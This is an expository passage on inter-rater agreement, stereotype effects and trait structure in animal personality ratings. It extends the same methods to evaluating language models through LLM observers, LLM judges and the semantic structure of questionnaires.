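Raters agree most on "dominant" and "submissive" in four of the table's six rows, and least on "erratic" in two. This fits the view that raters agree best on traits they can easily see. Rating "creative" or "sensitive", however, requires guessing what lies behind an act.

King paired each adjective with a short behavioral description to reduce guesswork. Weiss argues that these descriptions leave raters less freedom to decide what a word means. They can't have removed the problem, since agreement on "erratic" was only .10 even with a description.

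Agreement also falls when the animals hardly differ, so the ICC for "vigilant" may be close to zero because every cat watches its surroundings closely.

Agreement also depends on how often raters can see the relevant behavior, though this doesn't explain every difference. The cats' keepers agreed fairly well about which animals were fearful (.54) but hardly at all about which were fearful of novelty (.05), and they may rarely see a cat meet something new. Yet they agreed well about which cats were uninterested in novelty (.63), which they would have needed the same opportunities to judge.

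Traits that involve praise or blame may be even harder to rate. In the first round of bonobo ratings, agreement between single raters was .32 on Agreeableness, which covers words such as "helpful" and "sympathetic", and .60 or more on four of the other five dimensions. Connelly and Ones similarly found that people's agreeableness is harder for observers to judge accurately, especially if they don't know the person well. One explanation is that raters have different standards for what counts as kind.

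In the second round of bonobo ratings, which came more than five years later on average, mostly different raters assessed 42 of the animals. Their agreement on Agreeableness was .54. An ICC depends on which people did the rating and which animals they rated, so a low figure from one study does not prove that nobody can judge the trait.

### Does it help to know the animal well?

Gosling's review listed how well raters know the animal among the things that could affect agreement. A year later, Gosling and Vazire wrote that few studies had tested this directly, though it seems obvious that a keeper of ten years should be a better rater than one who started last week.

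Most studies cannot test whether knowing the animals improves agreement, because the researchers choose raters who already know them. *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)* (Gosling, 1998) reports generally high reliability among four observers who rated 34 hyenas they knew well. The bonobos' raters had known them for an average of almost six years. These studies show that familiar raters can agree, but without unfamiliar raters for comparison we can't tell how much the familiarity helped.

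The elephant handlers in *Tusks, testosterone and personality in male Asian elephants (Elephas maximus)* had a wider range of experience with their animals, from one day to 22 years, with a median of two years. If handlers with long experience agreed with each other more than newcomers did, that would be fairly direct evidence that knowing the animal helps.

Even familiar raters do not always agree with themselves. For *Caretaker Score Reliability for Personality Assessment of Bottlenose Dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)* (2021), Salas, Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues asked 24 caretakers to rate the dolphins in their care twice, three to four weeks apart. All had worked with each dolphin for more than a year. Ratings by the same caretaker correlated at about .62, and ratings by different caretakers at the same center correlated at .57 in the first round and .50 in the second. Caretakers therefore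 disagreed with each other only somewhat more than they disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Clearer questions or more raters might have helped more than extra time with the dolphins.

These figures are not directly comparable with the ICCs for the chimpanzees. Salas and colleagues calculated them across all 25 adjectives at once, and their model had no separate term for dolphins' average score on each adjective. If every caretaker thinks that dolphins are curious and not lazy, that shared view of the typical dolphin counts as agreement about individual dolphins. Cronbach called this problem stereotype accuracy.

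Research on people suggests that the kind of contact matters as well as the amount. Connelly and Ones found that family and friends judge personality most accurately, and that coworkers are less accurate even though they see the person often. A keeper who sees a chimpanzee only at feeding time may judge it more as a coworker would than as a friend would.

### How raters can agree and be wrong

In 1991 Kenny proposed the weighted-average model to explain how much two raters will agree. In this model, each rater's impression is an average of the acts she has seen and whatever else she brings to the judgment. Agreement therefore depends on several factors, only some of which also make the ratings more accurate: how many acts each rater has seen, how many they both saw, how similarly they interpret the same act, how consistently the subject behaves, and how much the raters have told each other.

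Stereotypes are the clearest example. Suppose two keepers have each seen n acts by an animal, none of them the same. Any two acts by the same animal correlate at c = .10, since a single act is a poor guide to a trait. The keepers also share a stereotype, perhaps based on the animal's size, which has nothing to do with how sociable it really is and carries the weight of w acts. In this simplified version of the model:

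agreement = (n²c + w²) / (n + n(n − 1)c + w²)

accuracy = n√c / √(n + n(n − 1)c + w²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between one keeper's rating and the animal's true tendency. The table compares keepers who have no stereotype (w = 0) with keepers whose stereotype counts as much as two acts (w = 2).

| Acts each keeper has seen | Agreement, no stereotype | Accuracy, no stereotype | Agreement, shared stereotype | Accuracy, shared stereotype |
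|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .18 | .43 | .71 | .25 |
| 10 | .53 | .73 | .61 | .66 |
| 50 | .85 | .92 | .85 | .91 |

After two acts, the keepers with the stereotype agree with each other far more than the keepers without it, but they are less accurate. As they see more of the animal, their agreement dips and then recovers, while their accuracy rises throughout. This would explain why Funder and Blackman's judges, who watched strangers on videotape, became more accurate with more viewing but barely agreed more. For the same reason, agreement among people who hardly know the subject, such as strangers who have seen only photographs of a dog, needs more checking than agreement among keepers who have known the animal for many years.

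Raters also agree more when they have watched the same acts, though this makes neither of them more accurate. Suppose that two keepers without a stereotype have each seen ten acts, and that their readings of the same act correlate at .50. Their ratings correlate at .53 if they saw different acts and at .74 if they saw the same ten. But the average of their ratings is less accurate when they saw the same acts (.78, compared with .83 for different acts), because they have seen ten acts between them instead of twenty.

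Conversation between raters also inflates agreement. If one of the keepers who saw different acts hears the other's rating and moves halfway towards it, agreement rises from .53 to .87. The average of their two ratings becomes slightly less accurate (.80 instead of .83), because the average now gives three times as much weight to the observations of the keeper who didn't change her rating as to the other's.

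Researchers told the bonobos' raters, the dolphins' caretakers and the elephants' handlers not to discuss their ratings. When two or three bonobo raters had worked together, Weiss and colleagues counted them as a single rater. But keepers at the same zoo have probably been talking about their animals for years, and an instruction can't undo that. If a few of them decided long ago that one chimpanzee is a bully, new keepers will probably have heard about it soon after they started.

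### Language models as observers

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, tried to give language models something like the informants that personality psychologists use. They created 100 subjects by telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a person with a given name, age, gender and personality. Each personality had a level from 1 to 6 on each of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

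GPT-4o also played 15 observers for each subject, five as friends, five as family members and five as people from work. Each observer talked with the subject in five everyday scenarios, without having seen the subject's assigned personality, and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire about the subject. The subject filled in the same questionnaire about itself, and Huang and Hadfi averaged the observers' answers.

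Sixteen recruits each read five of the conversations and rated the subject, so that the results could be checked against human judgment. The table gives rank correlations with their ratings.

| Trait | Observers' average | Subject's self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .48 | −.25 |
| Conscientiousness | .43 | .47 |
| Extraversion | .76 | .79 |
| Agreeableness | .85 | .63 |
| Neuroticism | .42 | .22 |

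Huang and Hadfi conclude that observer ratings match human ratings better than self-reports do, but the correlations alone are weak support for this. With 16 human ratings, a correlation of .42 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.1 to .75, so the difference between .42 and .22 could easily be chance. The observers' advantage on agreeableness is also uncertain, and they did slightly worse than self-reports on two traits.

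The comparison of absolute scores is more convincing. For all five traits and all three models, the observers' scores were closer to the human scores than the self-reports were. With GPT-4o, the observers' scores typically differed from the human scores by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale, and the self-reports by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The self-reports correlated at .93 or higher with the assigned personalities, so the subjects were probably repeating their instructions.

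One subject, Ethan, had the lowest possible level of agreeableness. He rated himself 1.7 on the trait, while his observers gave him an average of 3.0. In the conversation that Huang and Hadfi reproduce, he is unadventurous and a little unhelpful, but he apologizes and goes along with suggestions, so the observers' ratings seem more accurate.

This is weak evidence about chatbots in general. The subjects were characters played by one model, and Huang and Hadfi gave them personalities across the whole range. Raters agree much more easily about such a varied group than about commercial chatbots. We also don't know how well people agreed with each other about these characters, so we can't tell how much agreement to expect from the observers.

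Agreement among people rating real chatbots seems to be low. In Contreras's study, the models' average scores, each based on about 37 human ratings, had reliabilities between .31 and .62. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rating had a reliability between .01 and .04, compared with about .35 for a keeper's rating of an ape on one adjective. The chatbot raters' familiarity with the models was closer to a stranger's than a keeper's.

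### Why LLM judges are not independent raters

Huang and Hadfi found that adding observers improved the match with the assigned personalities up to about five to seven observers, and made little difference after that. They suggest that five to seven is the best number to use, and compare it to the small circle of close relationships that most people have. But the gain from averaging more raters levels off in this way for any raters. If one rater's reliability is .60, the Spearman-Brown formula gives .88 for the average of five raters and .96 for the average of fifteen.

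Averaging the 15 observers' ratings removes only some kinds of error, because the observers were the same model given different names, ages and relationships to the subject. They were like one keeper who watches an animal on 15 mornings and fills in the form each time under a different name. Averaging her forms would reduce the effect of unusual mornings and slips of the pen, but if she mistakes grimaces for smiles, all 15 forms will contain the mistake. An ICC among the observers, which Huang and Hadfi did not report, would have been closer to the dolphin caretakers' agreement with themselves than to agreement between caretakers.

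Using judges from different companies helps, but perhaps not much. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text, reward them for answers that similar groups of people prefer, and sometimes train them on the output of other models, so the judges are likely to share some mistakes. Contreras used judges from three providers, and their verbosity ratings still followed word count much more closely than people's ratings did. If judges all rated longer answers as more verbose, they would agree closely whether or not that is what people mean by verbosity.

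The resulting ICC can be misleading. Suppose that half the variance in each judge's ratings comes from real differences between chatbots, 30 percent from mistakes about particular chatbots that all the judges share, and 20 percent from each judge's own errors. Any two judges' ratings will correlate at .80, because the shared mistakes look like real differences. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of .95 for the average of five judges, which would allow that average to correlate with the truth at up to .98. The actual correlation is .77, and adding a thousand more judges would raise it only to .79.

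The ICC alone can't show whether LLM judges share mistakes, but comparing their ratings with people's can. If the judges agree with each other much better than they agree with a reliable average of human ratings, the extra agreement probably comes from something the judges share. People can share mistakes too, as the example of the floppy-eared dogs shows. But people are less likely to share the models' mistakes, so a trait rating is more likely to be accurate when both groups agree on it.

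### What it would mean to be familiar with a model

A keeper becomes familiar with a chimpanzee by spending years with him. It isn't obvious what the equivalent is for a language model. A person who has used a chatbot every day for a year has seen many acts, in the sense of Kenny's model, but they all come from conversations she started, on topics that interest her. The company may also have replaced the model several times that year without her noticing, in which case she has mistaken several models she knows slightly for one she knows well.

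Counting the transcripts a rater has read would be a more precise measure of familiarity, as long as they come from one version of the model and cover a range of users, tasks and system prompts. Huang and Hadfi's observers had very little familiarity by this measure. An observer playing the subject's cousin had only five short conversations to draw on. The assigned relationships still affected the ratings. Observers from work gave higher scores for conscientiousness than friends and family did, and family members gave higher scores for agreeableness than observers from work. Perhaps the subjects behaved differently in the different scenarios, as people do, or the observers may have assumed that people are diligent at work and kind to their relatives.

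An LLM judge may be familiar with the model it rates in a way no keeper is with an animal, because its training data may include that model's output, or it may be the same model. This familiarity is unlikely to make its ratings more accurate, since LLM judges tend to favor their own output.

If all the raters read the same 20 transcripts, they will agree partly because they saw the same acts, like the two keepers who watched the same ten acts. A better design would give each rater a different sample of transcripts from the same model version. Agreement would be lower, but it would have to come from something the model does across conversations, or from a belief about the model that the raters already shared.

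## Testing whether the trait structure comes from the raters

Raters can agree with each other and still share a mistaken belief about which traits go together. If every keeper at a zoo assumes that playful animals are also affectionate (an implicit personality theory), their ratings of the two traits will be correlated even if the animals that play most are no more affectionate than the others.

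Researchers usually look for such groupings with factor analysis, which finds sets of traits whose ratings correlate more with each other than with ratings of other traits. Each set counts as one broad dimension, or factor. King and Figueredo found six factors in their chimpanzee ratings. Five resembled the human Big Five, and the sixth, Dominance, combined traits that help an animal win contests. These factors might describe the chimpanzees or how keepers think about personality.

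### The systematic distortion hypothesis

Shweder and D'Andrade thought the second explanation was mostly right, at least for ratings of people. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, someone who rates others from memory can't recall which behaviors went together, so she relies on which words have similar meanings. For example, she remembers that a man was friendly and rates him as helpful too, because "friendly" and "helpful" are close in meaning.

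Shweder compared this to magical thinking. His examples included the Azande of central Africa, who treated ringworm with fowl droppings because the two resemble each other. He and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences group together in the way trait words suggest.

To test the hypothesis, they compared three sets of correlations or similarities:

- **Behavior:** Observers record what each person does as it happens, and the researcher calculates how the kinds of behavior correlate across people.
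- **Ratings:** The same observers later rate the same people from memory on the same categories, and the researcher calculates how the ratings correlate.
- **Meaning:** People judge how similar the category words are in meaning, without reference to anyone in particular.

With ten categories there are 45 pairs, so each set is a list of 45 numbers. The researcher then correlates the lists with each other. If raters report what they saw, the list from ratings should match the list from behavior. If they rely on word meanings, it should match the list from meaning instead. (A correlation between two such lists is a Mantel correlation. The pairs overlap, so researchers test whether it could be due to chance by shuffling the trait labels thousands of times.)

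Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed this comparison. The ratings correlated with word meaning at .75 on average, but with the recorded behavior at only about .25. The recorded behavior correlated with word meaning at .26.

A 1931 study by Theodore Newcomb shows some of the gap. Observers recorded the behavior of 30 boys at a summer camp and later rated them. For five kinds of behavior related to extraversion, such as telling stories about one's exploits and talking a lot at the table, the correlations averaged .16 in the daily records and .76 in the observers' later ratings.

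### Separating behavior from word meaning

A match between ratings and behavior doesn't settle the matter either, because both might follow word meaning. Partial correlation deals with this by estimating how well two lists match once we remove what each has in common with a third:

partial correlation = (RB − RM × BM) / √((1 − RM²) × (1 − BM²))

Here RB is the correlation between ratings and behavior, RM between ratings and meaning, and BM between behavior and meaning. Suppose that in a study of chimpanzees, RM = .75, RB = .45 and BM = .30. Then the top of the fraction is .45 − .225 = .225, the bottom is .63, and the partial correlation is about .36.

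In this invented study, word meaning accounts for some, but not most, of the match between ratings and behavior. The keepers' ratings still follow meaning more closely than behavior, so their beliefs about words probably exaggerate the real pattern. Shweder and D'Andrade's averages give a much lower partial correlation of about .09. This figure is rough because the averages come from seven different studies, but it shows why their data seemed to count so strongly against traits.

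The partial correlation may also be too strict. People may use "friendly" and "helpful" in similar ways because friendly people do tend to help. If so, controlling for the words' similarity in meaning also removes some of the real link between the traits.

### Ratings of strangers

In 1966, Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students to rate other students they had just met and had not spoken to. The ratings produced much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The strangers could not have learned this structure by watching each other, so it must have come from ideas they already had about which traits go together.

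This result shows that a familiar factor structure is poor evidence that the raters knew anything about their subjects. It doesn't show that the five factors exist only in raters' minds, though it is often read that way. People could have learned which traits go together from friends and relatives they know well, and then applied this knowledge to strangers. Their ratings would then have the right structure but be wrong about nearly every individual.

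Newcomb had noticed something similar at the summer camp. Ratings had a reliability of .71 for behavior that many raters had seen, such as lying around, and .64 for behavior that at most one of them had seen, such as making one's bed. Newcomb concluded that if raters agreed this well when they were guessing, their other ratings were suspect too.

Romer and Revelle think Newcomb was too quick to conclude this. If a boy is orderly in everything a rater has seen, the rater can reasonably guess that he makes his bed. But Newcomb had no data on whether the guesses were right, so we can't tell whose explanation is better.

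### Was the record of behavior at fault?

Shweder and D'Andrade treated the behavior recorded on the spot as the truth, and their critics attacked this assumption. Block, Weiss and Thorne (1979) argued that many things can weaken the correlations between kinds of behavior, including how a researcher defines them, and that frequency counts alone can't capture a complex psychological concept. (This Weiss is not the one who studies apes.)

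Unreliable counts are one likely problem. If counts of play and grooming each have a reliability of .40, and the underlying tendencies correlate at .60, the counts will correlate at only .24. Ratings sum up many occasions, so this problem affects them less. The correlations in the behavior lists may therefore be low partly because the animals were observed too little.

Romer and Revelle found a subtler problem in how observers record behavior. Typically an observer ticks only the category that best fits each moment. Romer and Revelle illustrate the result with eight traits arranged in a circle, from dominant through cold and submissive to warm and extraverted. Neighbors on the circle, such as "dominant" and "extraverted", are similar in meaning, with a correlation of .71. But if an observer sees one example of each trait and ticks one box each time, every pair of traits correlates at −.14,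 even pairs with similar meanings, because ticking one box means leaving the others blank.

They tested this on eight graduate students in psychology. Each student read 32 short descriptions of eight invented men, such as one about Rick being self-confident at a meeting. All four descriptions of a man showed the same trait. Four students ticked the trait that best fit each description, and the other four scored every description on all eight traits. Afterwards, all eight students rated the men from memory.

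| Correlation between lists | Students who ticked one trait | Students who scored all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from memory and word meaning | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate records and word meaning | .40 | .71 |
| Immediate records and ratings from memory | .45 | .91 |

The students who ticked one trait reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern. The pattern disappeared for the students who scored all eight, and memory seems to have added no distortion. Their immediate scores correlated .71 with word meaning and .91 with their later ratings. If meaning affected the later ratings only through the immediate scores, we would expect those ratings to correlate .71 × .91 = .65 with meaning, and the actual correlation was .63.

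This shows that a tick-box record can produce the appearance of distortion. It does not show what real behavior looks like, because the students never saw any. The descriptions already contained trait words, so the scores predictably followed the words' meanings.

A skeptic could also reply that the distortion happens earlier, while people are watching. Romer and Revelle answer that using a word according to its meaning is not a mistake. An observer has to know what praise is before she can record that someone gave it. I expect this answer to work for "dominant" and "assertive", which overlap by definition. It works less well for "playful" and "affectionate", because we can only learn whether playful chimpanzees are affectionate by observing chimpanzees.

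Shweder and D'Andrade replied to the complaint about counts that they were testing whether memory distorts what people saw, so they needed a simple record to compare with memory. That is a fair point, since a record made of ratings may share the raters' biases. A better record would keep the counts but let observers note several acts at once, and would cover enough occasions to make the counts reliable.

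Their own 1980 study partly addressed this. Three observers watched a video of four family members and could put a remark in more than one category. Even so, "advise" and "suggest" correlated at .00 in the immediate records and at .51 in the ratings from memory. Romer and Revelle suspect that the observers still picked only one of two near-synonyms. With only four people in the video, the correlations would be very imprecise in any case.

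### Acts and adjectives

The wording of the items also matters. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential contributions of linguistic factors to memory based ratings*, asked 225 students in Mannheim to imagine a person in a situation, such as an introvert in a pub. The students judged how often the person would do each of ten things, such as joke, smoke or criticize, and how well six adjectives, such as "lively" and "reserved", described the person. Another 30 students judged how similar the words were in meaning. The correlations among the adjectives matched these similarity judgments at .83, but those among the verbs did so at only .24.

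Semin and Greenslade conclude that the distortion comes from the type of word, not from a general weakness of human memory. For animal research, this favors items that describe acts over items that use only trait adjectives. King's questionnaire falls between the two because it pairs each adjective with a description of behavior.

But the students had no real person to describe, so their judgments about joking and smoking must also have come from beliefs. "Joke" and "smoke" do not mean similar things, yet someone may believe that extraverts do both. An implicit personality theory can therefore include beliefs that a list of word similarities misses. A low correlation between ratings and word meaning does not rule out the influence of such beliefs.

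### Factors in the behavior of animals

Trait words can't produce factors in coded behavior, which is why Gosling and Vazire cited van Hooff's study of chimpanzees and a study of baby octopuses by David Sinn and colleagues. Van Hooff's play factor included poking, pulling another animal's limb, and swinging or turning somersaults, while gentle contact such as grooming belonged to a separate affinity factor. A keeper who thinks playful animals are affectionate would not expect this separation.

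The octopus factors are even harder to explain as projection. The Arousal/Readiness factor combined head movements with changes in breathing, and few people have expectations about which octopuses do both. The other three factors (Active Engagement, Aggression and Avoidance/Disinterest) resembled those from an earlier study of octopuses.

Factors in behavior can also arise without any traits. The octopuses' Aggression factor included both grabbing a brush and pulling it, but an octopus can hardly pull a brush without grabbing it. Any chimpanzee in a playful mood may poke and somersault in the same hour. A factor describes lasting differences between animals only if it is computed from each animal's average over many occasions. The choice of which acts to record also limits what the analysis can find.

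Gosling and Vazire's point that trait structures differ between species also holds for orangutans. People's ratings of orangutans on a similar questionnaire produced five factors, without the separate Conscientiousness factor found in chimpanzees. Here too, the difference may come from raters holding different beliefs about each species, and different people usually rate each one. It would help to have the same keepers rate both species.

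### Removing the raters from the ratings

Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012), in *All too human?*, looked for the source of the structure within the ratings themselves. Suppose that two keepers at different zoos each rate four animals on how curious and how playful they are. Keeper 1 gives high scores and Keeper 2 gives low ones:

| Keeper | Animal | Curious | Playful | Curious, minus keeper's average | Playful, minus keeper's average |
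|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 7 | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | H | 7 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | J | 5 | 7 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | K | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | L | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | M | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | N | 2 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | P | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Across all eight animals, ratings of curiosity and playfulness correlate at .69, so a factor analysis would group the two traits together. But neither keeper rates her more curious animals as more playful. The correlation comes entirely from one keeper giving higher ratings than the other on both traits. Subtracting each keeper's average on each item from her ratings reduces the correlation to zero.

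Weiss and colleagues applied this idea to ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans in three ways:

1. They removed the differences between raters, both in overall generosity and on particular items, and then looked for dimensions in what remained. If the published dimensions came from differences between raters, as in the table, they should have disappeared. Instead, the analysis found them again.
2. They did the reverse, removing the differences between animals, both overall and on particular items. What remained was mostly disagreement between people rating the same animal. If the published dimensions came from the raters, they should have appeared here, but the analysis found a different set.
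3. They used multilevel factor analysis, which separates the differences between animals from the differences between raters within a single model. They looked for factors only among the animals and let the raters' differences correlate in any way at all. The factors were again similar to the published ones.

These analyses rule out the idea that the dimensions come from differences between raters, but a belief that all the raters share is harder to rule out. Suppose Keeper 1 has only watched how curious her animals are and assumes that curious animals are playful. She gives G and H a 7 on both traits and J and K a 5 on both. Subtracting her averages leaves the two traits perfectly correlated. If every other keeper makes the same assumption, the correlation will look like a fact about the animals.

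The second analysis offers some protection against this. If one keeper thinks G is unusually curious and also believes that curious animals are playful, she will rate G higher than her colleagues do on both traits. Shared beliefs should therefore affect the disagreements between keepers too, and Weiss and colleagues found different dimensions there. But those disagreements also include error and differences in how generously keepers rate, which could hide the effect of shared beliefs.

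Weiss and colleagues' results make projection less likely as the main source of the structure. They also attribute the similarity between human and ape personality to shared ancestry. Ratings alone can't show that, though they can remove one objection to it. Weiss and colleagues recommend using their analyses alongside tests of agreement, stability and links to other measures. The most direct addition would be Shweder and D'Andrade's comparison, with one group of people rating the apes and another recording what the apes do.

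### Language models that answer questionnaires

There are two ways the trait structure in a language model's ratings could come from the rating method rather than the model's personality. In self-report, the model's answers may correlate because the questions are similar. When an LLM judge rates transcripts of another model, the ratings may reflect the judge's assumptions about which traits go together. These problems have different solutions, so it helps to treat them separately.

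Semantic factor analysis shows how much structure a questionnaire's wording contains before anyone answers it. An embedding model, a language model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, produces similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Researchers then run a factor analysis on the similarities between the questions instead of on people's answers.

Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, did this with a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people. Their criteria for choosing the number of factors were tied between five and six, and a tie-breaking rule picked five. Three of the five factors each corresponded mainly to one Big Five trait. On an index where 1 means an identical factor, the match with the factors from people's answers ranged from .92 for openness to .52 for agreeableness.

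The embedding model recovered a good part of the Big Five without answering any questions, though it presumably has no personality traits. So if a chatbot's answers show the same five factors, we can't conclude that it has the five traits. The chatbot may just be giving similar answers to similar questions.

The other two factors mixed most of the extraversion questions with five of the agreeableness ones, perhaps because both describe warmth and sociability. The method also handles opposites badly. People who agree that they are the life of the party tend to disagree that they don't talk much, but the similarity between such opposites was about the same as between questions on different traits (.58 and .57). Overall, the similarity of two questions correlated at .46 with how alike people answered them, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

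Other studies that Yanitski and Westbury review also had mixed results. Using an older method that represents words rather than whole sentences, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues (2014) found that word meaning explained between 47 and 79 percent of the variation in the correlations within workplace surveys, but almost none of it in a Big Five questionnaire. In a 2026 study of 145 psychiatric symptoms, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in patients' answers but not in an analysis of the symptoms' wording. These symptoms presumably occur together because of how bodies work.

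When people's answers to two questions are correlated in a way the wording doesn't predict, the answers must contain information from somewhere else. Researchers could look for such information in language models by removing the correlations that wording predicts and checking whether the remaining ones match how the models behave.

The factors also depend on what varies in the analysis. When the persona prompt varies, the factors show which traits a model combines when it plays characters. Contreras's factors came from differences between models, so they could reflect something about the models, though they may also reflect the wording of the questions.

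### How closely models match human impressions

Both routes become more of a concern if language models have learned people's implicit personality theories. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has learned them.

Geng and colleagues took their human data from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". They counted two traits as close if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. For each scale, they then had the model play characters known for one end or the other, in situations where the two kinds of character would act differently. They recorded the numbers inside the network while it wrote its responses, averaged them for each end of the scale, and subtracted one average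 from the other to get a direction for the trait. They counted two traits as close in the model if their directions were similar.

The Mantel correlation between the human and model lists was .77 across 385 traits (73,920 pairs). Near-synonyms explain little of this, since the correlation was still .71 after Geng and colleagues removed pairs that people treat as almost interchangeable. The model's two main dimensions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of each other.

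The character names may have inflated the match. If the model plays the same villain for "cunning" and "cruel", the two directions will be similar because they share a character. When Geng and colleagues left the names out, the correlation on a set of 220 traits fell from .78 to .64. That is still substantial, so most of the match seems to come from the trait words and situations.

These results show that the model has learned which traits people think go together, not that it has a human-like personality. Geng and colleagues say that their human data describe shared impressions of the characters rather than the characters' true dispositions. In Shweder and D'Andrade's terms, the study compares human ratings with a model's associations between traits, and it has no record of behavior. The more closely the model's associations match the human ratings, the less surprising it is when its questionnaire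 answers have a human-like structure, and the less we can learn from that structure about the model's own behavior.

They also used the directions to read a personality from characters' lines of dialogue. For 256 characters not used to build the directions, the profiles correlated with people's ratings at a median of .33 across all traits. For about 5 percent of the characters, the correlation was zero or negative. Little John, whom people see as a warm companion, came out as cold and self-interested because he speaks bluntly. A chatbot's friendly tone could make it come out as warmer than it is.

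### LLM judges that rate transcripts

An LLM judge has the whole transcript in front of it, so it doesn't need to rely on memory as Newcomb's camp observers did. This removes distortion that comes from memory, but Romer and Revelle's experiment suggests that word meaning already affects ratings when people first interpret what they see. The judge may score a polite reply as warm, and then as honest and helpful, because these words often occur together in descriptions of people.

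Romer and Revelle described an ideal procedure in which a separate observer watches for each kind of behavior, so that no observer's view of one trait can affect the scores on another. They thought it might be utopian. It is easy with LLM judges, since a researcher can have the judge rate each trait in a separate conversation. This stops the judge from matching its scores for warmth to its earlier scores for helpfulness, but it can still use politeness as a sign of both.

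A better check is to run the three-way comparison on models, using three lists. The first would hold the correlations among the judge's trait ratings across many models. The second would hold the correlations among counts of specific acts in the same transcripts, such as refusals, apologies, unrequested warnings, and cases where the model drops a correct answer under pressure. A program or a separate group of people could do the counting. The third would hold the similarities in meaning between the trait words. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Contreras made this comparison, although Contreras had ratings from judges and people and measured some features of the responses, such as length.

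The small number of models would again be a serious limit, because 25 models give only a rough estimate of each correlation between two kinds of behavior. A list of such rough correlations would match the judge's ratings poorly even if the judge were accurate, so the researcher might wrongly blame the judge. Splitting each model's transcripts in half and comparing the lists from the two halves would show how much of the noise comes from having too few transcripts, but only adding models can reduce the rest.

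## Repeating the ratings over weeks, years and model versions

If a chimpanzee has a toothache in the week two keepers rate it, both may rate it as irritable. Their ratings would be accurate for that week but not after the tooth healed. To tell a trait from a temporary state, researchers rate the same subjects again later and compare the results.

### Three kinds of stability

Ratings can hold up in one way and change in another. In this invented example, keepers rate three chimpanzees from 1 to 7 and rate them again five years later (first rating → later rating):

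| Animal | Dominant | Playful | Curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 2 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| R | 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| S | 4 → 6 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 5 |

Every animal gained two points on dominance, so the average rose from 3 to 5. But S is still the most dominant and Q the least, so the ratings have perfect rank-order stability. Researchers measure this by correlating the first ratings with the later ones across subjects, which gives 1 here. On playfulness, the average stayed at 3 but the order reversed, so the correlation is −1.

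Profile stability, also called ipsative stability, is how consistent one animal's traits stay relative to each other. S went up two points on every trait, so it is still more dominant than curious and more curious than playful. Q was more playful than dominant, but that order has reversed.

Rank-order stability matters most for accuracy because a trait rating compares an individual with others. If all chimpanzees become more dominant as they mature, an early rating can still show which will be the most dominant. A change in the average is also hard to interpret because more generous raters would raise it even if no animal had changed.

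Researchers can also check whether one animal has changed by using the reliable change index. The index is the change in the animal's score divided by the standard error of the difference, which is roughly the size of change that measurement error alone tends to produce. An index above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a real change. If the standard error is 0.5, an animal that goes from 3.0 to 3.8 has an index of 1.6, so the change could easily be error.

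### Stable animals and stable opinions

If a keeper calls a chimpanzee a bully and says the same a year later, it may be because he still is one or because she hasn't changed her mind. Asking the same rater twice can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose 35 percent of the variance in a keeper's ratings comes from lasting differences between the animals, 25 percent from her own settled opinions about particular animals, and 40 percent from errors that won't recur. If she rates the animals again a year later, her two sets of ratings will correlate at .60. If a different keeper does the second round, the correlation will be .35, because the two keepers share only what they have both seen in the animals. Some of the first keeper's own opinions may be accurate, but repeating them isn't evidence that they are.

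Using new raters is therefore a stronger test, though the correlations will be lower. In this example, ratings by two keepers on the same day would also correlate at only .35, so a correlation of .35 between different keepers' ratings a year apart would mean that the animals' rank order hadn't changed at all. A retest correlation between different raters can only be interpreted by comparing it with their agreement at a single time.

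### Animals rated years apart

In *Subjective assessment of rhesus monkeys over four successive years* (Stevenson-Hinde, Stillwell-Barnes and Zunz, 1980), observers rated every monkey over a year old in a colony each November for four years. They used adjectives defined in terms of behavior, and each year the researchers scored the monkeys for confidence, excitability and sociability.

Adult males had higher confidence scores than adult females. This sex difference alone could produce some rank-order stability, since a rater who knew only each monkey's sex and believed males are confident would rank the males above the females every November. Calculating stability separately for males and females would remove this effect.

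Most of the long-term evidence on ratings of great apes comes from chimpanzees. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* (Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) reviews the earlier studies. Dutton (2008) compared ratings of 23 chimpanzees made three years apart and found strong correlations for most traits, but weaker ones for others, including "moody", "fearful" and "socially withdrawn". King and colleagues (2008) compared ratings of 51 chimpanzees over an average of 6.8 years.

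Rawlings and colleagues had staff at a research center in Texas rate 50 chimpanzees on a 40-item questionnaire in 2015 and 2016, and compared the results with ratings from about ten years earlier. The two studies used different questionnaires, so the traits in the table match only roughly.

| Trait | 51 chimpanzees, 6.8 years | 50 chimpanzees, about 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .74 | .85 |
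| Openness | .70 | .60 |
| Reactivity (or low conscientiousness) | .51 | .66 |
| Extraversion | .48 | .71 |
| Agreeableness | .39 | .54 |

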